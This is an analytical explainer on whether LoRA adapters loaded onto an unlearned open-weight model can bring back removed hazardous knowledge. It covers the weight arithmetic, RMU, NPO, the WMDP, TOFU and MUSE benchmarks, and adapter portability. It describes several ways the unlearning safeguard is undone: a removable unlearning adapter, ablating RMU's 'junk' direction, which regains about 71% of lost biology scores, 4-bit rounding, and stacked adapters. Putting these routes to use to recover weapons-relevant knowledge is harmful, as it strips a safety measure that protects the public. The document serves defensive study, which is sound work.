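# Do LoRA adapters trained on the original model bring back what unlearning removed?

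## Adapters, unlearning and the question of combining them

Several developers of large language models publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine what a model outputs, so anyone can download and change these open-weight models. Users commonly do this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the published weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for one purpose such as summarising contracts. To remove something from a model, developers use machine unlearning, which alters the weights so that the model no longer handles chosen material, such as a private person's records or laboratory knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

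Adapters and unlearning can be combined when a developer re-releases a model. Suppose a developer publishes a model in spring, and a user trains a contract-summarising adapter on it. In autumn the developer uses unlearning to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the model and publishes the result as a new version. The user loads the same adapter onto the new version and gets no error message. The spring release is the original model, and the autumn release is the unlearned model. An old adapter is one trained on the original model and loaded onto the unlearned model with no further training. A new adapter is one trained on the unlearned model.

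*Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes a growing number of public LoRA modules on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai. A developer who unlearns a model has no practical way to recall adapters already trained on the original. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the direct experiment with a language model, which would load old adapters onto an unlearned model and test whether the removed biology knowledge returns along with the ability to summarize contracts. The answer therefore has to come from the weight arithmetic and related experiments.

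### What an adapter adds

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Each matrix multiplies a list of numbers that represents the text at that point, a vector x, and yields a new list for the next step. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the matrix and learn only a correction to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is the frozen matrix, with d rows and k columns, and W' is the matrix that the adapted model effectively uses. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number that the user picks. The constant α scales the added term (α/r)BA, which is the adapter change, or D. A maps the input to r numbers and B maps those to the d outputs, so the adapter can change the matrix's output along at most r directions.

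In one layer, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is about 0.8% of that number. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) puts adapters for a whole model at often around 1–2% of the model's size. The figure can be far lower. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only two kinds of matrix in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

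Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so D is zero and the model behaves as before. Each training step then computes its error with W in place. The trained A and B therefore hold a correction specific to this W and this task, but no copy of W. A user can merge D into the weights, subtract it again, or add the changes from two or more adapters at once, which is called stacking.

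The change an adapter makes depends on the scale as well as the two matrices. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation for the widely used PEFT software library describes a variant that divides α by the square root of r instead of by r. With α and r both at 16, the usual factor is 1 and the variant's is 4, so the same A and B can give a change four times as large.

### What unlearning aims at, and three ways of doing it

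The cleanest way to make a model forget some training data is to retrain it from scratch without that data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data to be removed (the forget set) and still performs well on the data to be kept (the retain set). Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the strict version. Because training involves chance, they compare distributions of models. Exact unlearning must produce the same distribution of models as retraining, while approximate unlearning allows a gap up to a stated tolerance. Retraining a large model costs too much to be routine, so practical methods adjust the original model instead. The unlearning change, U, is the adjusted weights minus the original weights.

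The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. Training lowers the prediction loss, which is small when the model gives the correct next word a high probability. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, which should roughly undo the model's learning of that material. But the loss has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues show on a toy classifier that the push on the weights stays constant even for examples the model already gets wrong, so the weights keep moving. In their language-model runs, general performance quickly dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Developers usually add a second term that keeps the loss low on the retain set, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

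Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their remedy. Preference training normally shows a model pairs of answers, one better and one worse. NPO keeps only the worse half and treats each forget-set answer as one to avoid. Write p for the probability that the current model gives such an answer and p₀ for the probability under the original model. The loss is then the average over the forget set of

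(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a setting above zero. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent push multiplied by a weight, 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β). The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely, so the method eases off on material already dealt with. How soon depends on β. Once an answer has become a hundred times less likely than it was, the weight is about 2% at β = 1 and still about 77% at β = 0.1; as β goes to zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that NPO drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly, and they report the first reasonable results when a model has to forget half or more of a test collection, where earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

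Representation methods act on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers pass on. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes as still among the most widely used methods. RMU works on the activations at one chosen layer. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), training pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector of chosen length and keeps those for retain-set text close to the original model's. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. One edition of that paper has a version called CUT, which steers along the difference between the activations for a prompt that begins "You are a novice at" some topic and one that begins "You are an expert at" it.

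Li and colleagues compute the loss at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it. In a model of about thirty layers, U is therefore zero in almost every layer, and most of an old adapter is applied to the same weights it was trained on, although the layers after the edit receive altered input. The choice of layers is adjustable, however, and gradient ascent or NPO applied to all the weights leaves no layer unchanged.

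Other methods include task vectors, in which a developer fine-tunes the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Applying an adapter involves the same kind of arithmetic.

### The test sets

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from Li and colleagues, is one of three public test sets that recur in this literature. The version that describes CUT, an unlearning method, has 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so random guessing scores about 25%. In their main result, CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model also lost much of its ordinary knowledge of virology.

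Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, test unlearning on invented facts, which a model could not have picked up from the web. With the help of GPT-4, they wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs for each of 200 fictitious authors, trained models on them, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because these pairs are the only source of the facts, they can also train a reference model without the forget set and compare the unlearned model with it.

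*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores six properties, including whether the model still reproduces passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether an outsider can tell that they were in the training data. Of eight methods tried on seven-billion-parameter models, only one avoided severe leakage about whether passages were in the training data.

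Unlearning benchmarks use different reference points, which matters when testing old adapters. Yoon and colleagues note that TOFU, and MUSE in its privacy test, compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, while WMDP counts lower accuracy as success. On TOFU, an experimenter can tell how a model that never knew the facts would score, with or without an adapter. On WMDP, the nearest substitute is the 25% expected from guessing, which a model can beat with general biology knowledge alone.

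### Suppression and removal

A low forget-set score shows that the model does not give the answers to those questions in that format. The knowledge may still be in the weights, with something blocking its output. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use the term behavioural suppression for a blocked output whose source remains potentially recoverable, and they add that changing a model's parameters does not by itself establish removal. This matters for all three methods above because they rewrite weights, and a weight edit can just as well block a fact as delete it. Removal, in the demanding sense of *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), would mean that the weights carry almost no information about the forget set.

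Researchers disagree about whether RMU removes knowledge or only suppresses it. Li and colleagues interpret their CUT results as removal. Their linear probes, simple classifiers trained to pick the right WMDP answer from the model's activations at each layer, did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a jailbreak prompt broke the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500, though they tested just one prompt from each of two subject areas. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, cite later work that attributes a large part of the effect of representation misdirection to noise that the model injects when it detects hazardous text, which leaves the knowledge itself largely intact. They hold that methods built on fine-tuning typically mask capabilities. *LLM Unlearning for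 Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression.

The masking account fits the evidence better. If the edit adds a lot of noise to the activations, a probe reading them will find little, even when the later layers, which the edit never touched, would still process clean activations correctly. The jailbreak search changes only the prompt. An adapter changes the weights, which neither test does.

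An old adapter can't bring knowledge back if unlearning removed it from the weights and the adapter never contained it. If unlearning only blocked the knowledge, an old adapter might disturb the block, depending on how D and U interact when added together.

### Why an old adapter loads

Successfully loading an adapter onto an unlearned model doesn't show whether it brings back what unlearning removed. According to Hugging Face's documentation for the PEFT library, a configuration lists the layers to adapt by name, and the rank and the shape of each layer's weight matrix W determine the sizes of A and B. If the model has a layer with that name and shape, the software can add D to W whatever values W contains. An adapter made for a matrix 4,096 wide will fail to load onto one 5,120 wide, but it will load onto a 4,096-wide matrix of random numbers.

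Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all change the values in a model's existing weight matrices but leave the layers' names and dimensions the same. An adapter trained on the original model therefore loads onto the unlearned model without errors, which shows only that the two models share an architecture.

Some recent methods store the unlearning outside the original weights. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) inserts small modules after certain blocks of the network and leaves the original weights fixed, so removing the modules restores the original computation. *BLADE* (2026) trains the unlearning as a LoRA adapter and lists as an advantage that switching the adapter off leaves the original model intact. This suits a developer who serves the model from its own machines. A developer who published the weights this way would be releasing the original model with a removable part, and a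 user could get the knowledge back without any old adapter. This could happen by accident if activating the contract adapter deactivated the unlearning one. Merging the unlearning adapter into the weights before release prevents this and puts the model in the same position as one unlearned by NPO.

### Two questions to keep apart

The contract adapter learned a correction to the original weights, and unlearning has since changed those weights, so the adapter's skill may not fully carry over. Its portability is the part of that skill that survives the change. An experimenter can measure it by comparing how well the adapter handles contracts on the unlearned model and on the original.

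Whether the removed knowledge returns is a separate matter, and the experimenter measures that on the forget set. The useful quantity is the recovered share, the part of the lost performance that comes back when the adapter goes on. Zephyr-7B lost 36.2 points on the WMDP biology questions in the experiment by Li and colleagues. If an old adapter were to lift the unlearned model from 29.3% to 47.4%, the recovered share would be one half. (The 47.4 is invented for illustration; nobody has reported such a measurement.)

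An old adapter might summarise contracts as well as ever on the unlearned model while the biology score stays near chance. It might also lose that skill and still disrupt the unlearning enough for the model to answer biology questions again. Evidence that adapters still work after an ordinary version update therefore bears on whether an adapter keeps its skill, but leaves open whether it brings back the removed knowledge.

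An adapter can also appear to bring back removed knowledge when it is supplying its own. Some adapters were trained on text that overlaps with the forget set, as an adapter for summarising virology papers would be. Loaded onto the unlearned model, such an adapter could raise the biology score with facts stored in its own A and B matrices, even if none of the original model's knowledge returned. The user may see the same result either way, but the developer would need a different fix, because better unlearning of the original model would not remove what the adapter learned.

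## Adding an adapter to an unlearned model: what the weights become

### Look at the files first

The user with the contract adapter should start with the files the developer published. If the unlearning comes as a separate small adapter, as it can with *BLADE*, removing that adapter restores the original model exactly. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) describes another such method, ELM, which trains low-rank adapters on a model's early layers. For Zephyr-7B and the WMDP topics, Bau Lab publishes the result as a configuration file, adapter_config.json, and a 5.0-megabyte file of adapter weights. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take about 14 gigabytes, so the adapter file can't contain the model. It holds only the unlearning change, so users have to load the original Zephyr-7B with it.

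If the unlearning adapter stays active alongside the contract adapter, or if the developer merged the unlearning into the weights before release, the outcome depends on how U and D combine.

### The order of addition does not matter

Write W₀ for one weight matrix of the original model. The unlearned model has W₀ + U in its place, and loading an old adapter adds D. Matrix addition gives the same result in any order, so

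W₀ + U + D = W₀ + D + U

The left side is the unlearned model with the old adapter added, and the right side is the original model fine-tuned with the adapter, with the unlearning change added last. Apart from tiny rounding errors, both have the same weights, so they give the same output to every prompt. This makes a second group of experiments relevant, in which researchers add a ready-made unlearning change to an already fine-tuned model.

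The U on the right side must be the change computed on the original model. If the developer ran NPO on the fine-tuned model instead, the gradients would differ at every step and produce a different change. D must also be the same on both sides. This is true for plain LoRA, where D depends only on A, B and the scaling factor, but not for variants that also rescale the base weight matrix.

The identity applies only to the weights. Applying U and D together may change a model's score on the forget set by more or less than the sum of their separate effects, and much of the uncertainty about old adapters comes from this.

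### Three ways the knowledge could return

For an input x, the combined layer computes W₀x + Ux + Dx, which still includes the original layer's output, W₀x. The knowledge could return because D cancels part of U, because D carries the knowledge itself, or because D shifts the activations so that the suppression no longer triggers.

If D equaled −U in every matrix, it would cancel the unlearning and restore the original model. Partial cancellation would restore part of it. But D acts in at most r directions, so adding it to U can lower the rank of U, the number of independent directions in which U acts, by at most r. If U has rank 1,000 in some matrix and the adapter has rank 16, at least 984 directions of U remain whatever A and B contain. At best, the adapter could remove the 16 largest.

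Full fine-tuning probably produces a U of high rank, because it adds up a great many rank-one updates. *RepSelect* (2026) explains that each token contributes one, the outer product of the gradient at the layer's output and the activation at its input. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which tests relatives of RMU, trains for 500 steps on batches of four samples with up to 500 tokens each. That makes up to a million rank-one terms, in matrices whose rank cannot exceed a few thousand. Unlearning through an adapter, as in ELM, limits the rank of U to that of the adapter, so an old adapter of equal or higher rank could in principle cancel all of U.

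The limit on rank is weaker than it looks, though, because D only has to cancel U on the inputs that forget-set text produces to bring back the knowledge, and those inputs may use far fewer directions than the whole matrix has. The better reason to doubt cancellation is that a contract adapter is trained before U exists, so nothing in its training pushes D towards −U.

An adapter trained on text close to the forget set is the likely exception. Gradient ascent reverses that kind of training, so an old adapter for virology papers could systematically oppose U.

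The virology adapter may also hold forget-set facts in its own A and B matrices, in which case U hardly matters. How many it holds depends on which facts the original model already contained. Training corrects prediction errors, and there was little to correct where the original model already predicted the next word with near certainty. An old adapter trained on facts the original model contained may therefore have stored few of them, because W₀ supplied them during training, while an adapter trained on facts the model lacked had to store them itself.

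D in the early layers can also change the effect of U in later layers by shifting the activations they receive. If a later layer's input changes from x to x + δ, its unlearning term changes from Ux to Ux + Uδ. The Uδ term exists only when both weight changes are present, so testing the adapter on the original model can't reveal it. If the suppression works by detecting forget-set text and then disrupting the output, this shift could stop the detection even if D doesn't resemble −U or contain any biological facts.

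Work on continued training gives some support for this. The unlearning method LUNAR changes a single matrix, and the change has a rank close to one. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* found that later training that revived the knowledge mostly changed earlier layers instead of undoing that edit. That training rewarded correct forget-set answers, so the result shows that knowledge can return this way, but not how often a contract adapter would cause it to.

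### Why the shift needs a nonlinear model

The same change to the weights can have no effect in one model and a large effect in another, because language models are far from linear in their weights. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, and the functions between matrices flatten or cut off some signals. If the forget-set score were a linear function of the weights, D would change it by the same amount on every model, so an adapter that left the original model's biology score unchanged would also leave the unlearned model's unchanged.

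A toy model with one number shows this. Let s be the strength of a suppression signal and let the score on the forget set be

score = 2 × gate, where gate = 1 − s, clipped to stay between 0 and 1

The original model has s = 0. Unlearning raises s to 1.5. The old adapter lowers s by 1 as a side effect of whatever it learned.

| Model | s | Gate | Score | Score without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
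| Original | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Original with adapter | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Unlearned | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Unlearned with adapter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The adapter lowers s, which has no visible effect on the original model because the gate is already fully open. On the unlearned model, the same adapter raises the score from 0 to 1, a recovered share of one half. Without the clipping, which is the only nonlinear step, the adapter would add 2 to both models' scores (last column), and anyone testing it on the original model would notice.

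An adapter that lowers s by only 0.5 leaves the unlearned model at s = 1, where the gate is still shut and the score is 0. Stacking two such adapters lowers s to 0.5 and restores half the score. If real suppression has a similar threshold, a developer who tests old adapters one at a time could miss a pair that together bring the knowledge back.

The toy model assumes that the knowledge is intact behind the gate. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the score would be 0 × gate, so opening the gate could not raise it. The toy model also assumes how the adapter affects s. A real adapter might leave s unchanged or raise it.

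### How large the unlearning change is, and where it sits

Measured values of U are mostly small. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) computes the size of U as the square root of the summed squares of all weight changes in the model. On the TOFU benchmark with Llama-3.2-1B, the average size over three forget sets was 0.88 for gradient ascent, 0.75 for NPO and 0.77 for RMU. The model has roughly 1.2 billion weights, so a size of 0.75 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.00002 per weight. Methods that unlearn by setting selected weights to zero gave sizes between 81 and 121 on the same model. Researchers also use the size of U to predict how well unlearning resists further training, with mixed success.

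The location of U depends on the method. RMU edits only the layer where it steers the activations and the two layers before it, which are layers 5, 6 and 7 in the RMU runs of *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025). *Beyond Forgetting* follows the original RMU work and updates only the down-projection in the edited layers, the matrix that writes the feed-forward part's result back into the running activations. A 32-layer Llama-type model has seven main matrices per layer, or 224 in total, and this recipe changes three of them.

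Many adapters would therefore not change the matrices that RMU edited. An adapter that covers only the attention matrices shares no entries with U, so the two cannot cancel inside a matrix. Their effects could still interact, because all layers add their outputs to the same running activations, and the adapter's changes in the first seven layers alter the inputs to the edited matrices.

NPO changes the model in other places. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) measured the relative weight change in each layer for NPO, ordinary preference training and its own method, REPO. All three changed later layers more than earlier ones, and REPO changed them most. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations on the same text before and after unlearning. They stayed very close through the first two-thirds of the layers and then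 diverged sharply. The paper concludes that unlearning alters how the model reaches its output but leaves the encoding of the sensitive knowledge largely intact. Similar early activations don't prove that the knowledge is there, but they fit suppression better than removal. They also suggest that much of an old adapter sits in layers before the edited ones, where it can shift their inputs.

### How shallow RMU is

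*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from the summer of 2024, takes the closest look at what U does inside a model. It compared Zephyr-7B with the published RMU version on hazardous prompts. At the output of layer 7, the two models' activations diverged sharply, and those in the RMU model suddenly became larger. The proposed explanation is that the edited layers add a large, fixed "junk" vector when the prompt is hazardous, which makes everything after them incoherent.

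To test this, the note estimated the junk direction for each topic by averaging the difference between the two models' activations, then stopped the RMU model from writing in those directions. The model became coherent again and regained about 71% of the lost WMDP score in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. It answered one hazardous question fluently but got the fact wrong.

So a good part of the biology knowledge had stayed in the weights, and a very simple change released it. Removing one direction from a matrix's output is a rank-one change to that matrix, well within the reach of an ordinary LoRA adapter. But the note found the directions by comparing the original and unlearned models on hazardous prompts. An old adapter would not be aimed at those directions, because its training involved no such comparison. The 71% shows how much knowledge could be released in one model, but it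 is weak evidence of how likely a contract adapter is to release it.

The remaining 29% has no settled explanation. The note suggests that RMU repurposes neurons that used to help with hazardous questions by turning their output weights towards the junk direction, so their old contribution is gone. Preliminary tests were inconclusive. The investigation took a few days and covered one pair of models. If the suggestion is right, part of RMU's effect is closer to removal, and an adapter that only blocked the junk vector would not undo that part.

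### What 4-bit rounding adds

People who run models on modest hardware often store the weights with fewer bits by rounding each one to one of a few allowed values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that rounding to 4 bits could undo unlearning, and explained this by the size of U. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. With N bits, the step between allowed values is the largest weight in a block divided by 2^(N−1), so the step at 4 bits is 16 times as wide as at 8 bits. If a weight's values in W₀ and W₀ + U fall in the same interval, both round to the same value and the unlearning disappears from that weight.

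Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8, which makes the 4-bit step 0.1. A change of 0.00002 would then push a randomly placed weight into a different interval about once in 5,000 cases. The few weights that change intervals move by a full step, but nearly all weights are the same in the two rounded models.

Abitante and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning often changes the weights too little to survive 4-bit rounding. They blame the low learning rates, around 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, that developers use to protect the retain set. They didn't measure the weight changes, and their results give the claim little support. They unlearned Llama-2-7B on MUSE with six variants of gradient ascent and NPO, and after 4-bit rounding the question-answering score on the forget set mostly fell. The largest rise was 1.4 points, for NPO on the Harry Potter books. Some of the models had little to recover because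 unlearning had barely lowered their scores. Gradient ascent with one of the retain terms scored 63.1 on the news articles, against 63.7 for the original model.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, found much stronger recovery with the same model and the same news articles. They report that the unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the original's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after 4-bit rounding. With the same combination of gradient ascent and retain term, the score rose from 27.1 to 50.9. Their model had forgotten far more than the one in the other study, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

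The effect of rounding also depends on which weights are rounded. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) unlearned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TOFU with LoRA adapters and then simulated 4-bit rounding in the adapter's weights. Accuracy on the forget set rose from 2.8% to 26.2% for gradient ascent, and from 0.8% to 15.1% for a version with a retain term. When they instead merged the adapter into the model and then applied a standard 4-bit format, the forgotten answers did not return. Their 8-bit results are hard to interpret because every method scored exactly zero, including several that had failed to unlearn anything at full precision. The unlearning in *RepSelect* also survived 4-bit rounding. On WMDP biology questions, *RepSelect* lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average probability for the right answer from 16.0% to 2.0%, and the probability was 1.9% after rounding.

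What rounding implies for old adapters depends largely on why it brings knowledge back. If the rounding grid is too coarse to register U, rounding may cancel U by returning most weights to the values the original model would have after rounding. An adapter can't cancel U this way. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation. They plotted the losses around an unlearned model along two random directions and found that the forget loss changed much more sharply than the retain loss, which they take to mean that unlearning holds only in a narrow region of weight space. If so, any large enough change to the weights, including one from an old adapter, could end the forgetting. The rounding experiments can't separate the two explanations, because rounding both changes the weights and hides U.

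Rounding an unlearned model to 4-bit weights may bring back knowledge by itself. Anyone who tests an old adapter on top of the rounded model also needs to test the same rounded model without the adapter, or they could attribute the effect of rounding to the adapter.

### Measuring how U and D overlap

Someone who has the original weights, the unlearned weights and the adapter can compute how the two changes relate before running any benchmark. The size of U or D in one matrix, written ‖U‖ or ‖D‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine for one matrix is then

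cos(U, D) = ⟨U, D⟩ / (‖U‖ ‖D‖)

where ⟨U, D⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A value of −1 means exactly opposite directions, and 0 means no overlap. Two unrelated random changes to a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.00024 in either direction, one divided by the square root of the number of entries.

The cosine alone can mislead, because cancellation also depends on how large D is compared with U. The share of U that D cancels along U's direction is −⟨U, D⟩ / ‖U‖², or equivalently −cos(U, D) × ‖D‖ / ‖U‖. If D is ten times as large as U in some matrix, a cosine of −0.05 means that D cancels half of U, even though the cosine is close to zero. At the chance level of 0.00024, an adapter of the same size would cancel about a quarter of one percent. Since U from full fine-tuning tends to be small, the ratio of the sizes deserves as much attention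 as the cosine.

The tester can also compare U and D on actual inputs by feeding forget-set text to the model, recording the activations x that enter each edited matrix, and computing the sizes of Ux and Dx. An adapter trained on contracts may be large as a matrix but barely respond to biology text, in which case Dx will be small. The cosine between Ux and Dx shows whether the two push the layer's output in opposite directions. The adapter can change x itself, so the tester should record x on the unlearned model both with and without the adapter. If Ux is smaller with the adapter on, the edited layers are disrupting forget-set text less than they do without it.

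The computation is fast. Chen and colleagues developed a related score that compares U with the weights most active on forget-set and retain-set text, using 128 sequences of 256 tokens from each set. On a single graphics card, the calculation took 25 seconds for a one-billion-parameter model and about four minutes for a 14-billion-parameter one.

None of these numbers can show that knowledge returns. A large change to the weights can lower accuracy less than a small one. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B until the total change was about 404, and accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. RMU's change to the same model had a size of only 26.3 but lowered accuracy to 47.9%. Chen and colleagues also found that individual cosines were highest for changes that simply wrecked the model. *One Modality to Forget Them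 All* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that handle both images and text. Unlearning from text and unlearning from images produced changes of very similar size in each layer, yet the forgetting carried over to the other type of input in only one direction.

A cosine of zero doesn't show that an adapter is safe either. An attention-only adapter on an RMU model has no overlap with U by construction, but it could still shift the activations that reach the edited layers. The measurements on inputs can also miss thresholds. In the toy model, lowering s by 0.5 restores nothing and lowering it by 1 restores half the score, but the sizes of Ux and Dx don't show where such a threshold lies. The overlap measures can still help a developer with many old adapters decide which ones to test on the forget set first.

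## Do adapters keep working when the model underneath changes?

A user who loads the contract adapter onto the autumn release first wants to know whether it still summarises contracts. The evidence comes from ordinary version updates, in which a developer trains a model further and researchers load an adapter made for the earlier version onto the later one (the "updated model"). A "retrained adapter" is trained for the same task on the updated model.

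### An early success on Mistral-7B

Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the simplest version of the test in *PortLLM*. They trained rank-8 adapters for seven language tasks on Mistral-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model. To imitate a version update, they then trained Mistral-7B further on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with reasoning written by GPT models, and added the old adapters to the updated model without retraining them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the tasks. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, WNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and GSM8K contains school maths word problems.

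| Model | BoolQ | WNLI | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.58 | 57.76 | 6.37 |
| Original with adapter | 91.01 | 83.11 | 34.04 |
| Updated | 87.46 | 57.72 | 15.16 |
| Updated with old adapter | 90.24 | 83.10 | 41.32 |
| Updated with retrained adapter | 90.67 | 82.08 | 34.95 |

On BoolQ, the old adapter scored within half a point of the retrained one. Its gain shrank from 7.4 points on the original model to 2.8 on the updated one, because the update had already provided part of that improvement. On WNLI, where the update changed nothing, the adapter added 25 points to either model.

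The GSM8K result is odder, since the old adapter beat the retrained one by 6.4 points. Khan and colleagues think the old adapter built on the update's improvement to the model's maths. The retrained adapter may simply have been undertrained, since each GSM8K adapter was trained for only one epoch.

The result held in other set-ups. With three other instruction collections in place of OpenOrca, the old adapter scored between 80.28 and 84.51 on WNLI. Across four model families, it scored at most four points lower on the updated model than on its original model, with the largest drop for Llama 2 7B on WNLI. In most of these runs the update was a rank-64 LoRA adapter, but updating all the weights gave similar scores (89.88 on BoolQ and 41.24 on GSM8K).

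All of these updates were mild, adding general instruction data and removing nothing. The original model also solved only 6% of the GSM8K problems, so the adapter may have partly taught it to set out answers properly, a habit that further instruction training would hardly disturb.

### Why "negligible" is the wrong test

Khan and colleagues also offer an explanation. Write W₁ for a weight matrix of the updated model, D for the old adapter's change and D′ for the retrained adapter's change. Then

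W₁ + D′ = (W₁ + D) + (D′ − D)

The left side is the model the user would get by retraining. The first bracket is the model with the old adapter, and the second is the error from not retraining. Khan and colleagues call this error negligible because it is small and has low rank, while the weights have full rank. For BoolQ, they measured the size of D′ − D at 0.21, compared with 16.80 for W₁ + D. For WNLI, W₁ + D was 194 times as large as D′ − D.

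But the adapter is also tiny compared with the full weights, and it has low rank. By the same reasoning, the user could drop the retrained adapter D′ altogether, because that also changes the weights by a negligible amount. In the experiment, dropping it lowered scores by 3.2 points on BoolQ, 24.4 on WNLI and 19.8 on GSM8K. So this reasoning cannot explain why the old adapter works.

The error has to be compared with the adapter's own size, as the ratio

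‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D′‖

This is 0 if the two adapters are identical. For two adapters of equal size it is about 1.41 if they are unrelated and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The comparison in *PortLLM* sets the difference only against the full weights, and a difference of 0.21 fits very different cases. If each adapter had a size of 0.15, two unrelated adapters would differ by 0.15 × 1.41, which is 0.21. If each had a size of 1, the same 0.21 would mean a cosine of about 0.98, or near agreement. (Both sizes are invented for illustration.)

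Even a high ratio wouldn't prove that the old adapter fails, because training starts from random numbers in A and two adapters can learn the same skill through different weight changes. It is more useful to check how the update changes the adapter's input. If the r numbers that A computes from an input stay roughly the same, the adapter adds roughly the same correction as before, and its skill should survive as long as the later layers still use that correction in the same way. If the update changes the activations in the directions that A reads, the adapter receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

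The size argument would also be misleading for unlearning. The unlearning update U is usually small relative to the weights too, but it still makes a model stop answering questions.

### Updates that cost the adapter some of its skill

Later studies tested adapters on models that had changed more. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news in turn, with 6,000 steps for each. After each stage, the researchers loaded an adapter trained on the original model for MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 academic subjects. The updated model always scored higher with the adapter than without it, but lower than the original model with the adapter.

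The no-adapter baseline was easy to beat. In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.2% on MMLU without an adapter, about what guessing gives on four choices. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports 66.8% for the same model. The model could evidently answer far more questions correctly than the lower score suggests, and was probably not giving its answers in the expected format. An old adapter could beat 26.2% just by fixing the format.

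The old adapter did best after the fourth stage, although by then the model had gone through the most additional training. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because news resembles the text Llama originally learned from. So the number of training steps since the original model is a poor guide to how well an adapter will work on the updated one.

They also searched for the best weight to give the old adapter, over six tasks and three sources of update data. The best weights were all between 1.4 and 1.9, above the normal weight of 1, so the old adapter seems to need a higher weight to compensate for the changed model. This evidence is indirect, because the search mixed the adapter with a compressed copy of the version update and used the mixture as a starting point for retraining. The mixing also makes their figures for unweighted reuse hard to interpret (35.6% on a news-topic task, against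 77.2% for the best mixture). Their formula adds the mixture to a model that already contains the update, so giving the update a weight of 1 would count it twice.

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, using a real product update. The company behind the Qwen models had updated Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has the same layers and vocabulary but different weights. The study used personal adapters for 19 users, each trained to predict which of 15 tags that user would give a film. The adapters scored 58.9% on average on the old model and 51.6% when copied to the new one. An adapter trained on the new model with other people's films scored 44.5%, and retraining on each user's own history gave 58.3%. Measured against those last two scores, the copied adapters kept about half of the gain from personal training.

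Averages also hide changes in individual answers. After the refresh, adapters mistagged 23% of the films they had tagged correctly before, and results were worse for 18 of the 19 users. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to changed activations, since the refresh altered both the model's weights and how it encodes word positions. Common unlearning methods don't change the position encoding, so this refresh probably disrupts an adapter more than unlearning would if the adapter's topic lies outside the forget set.

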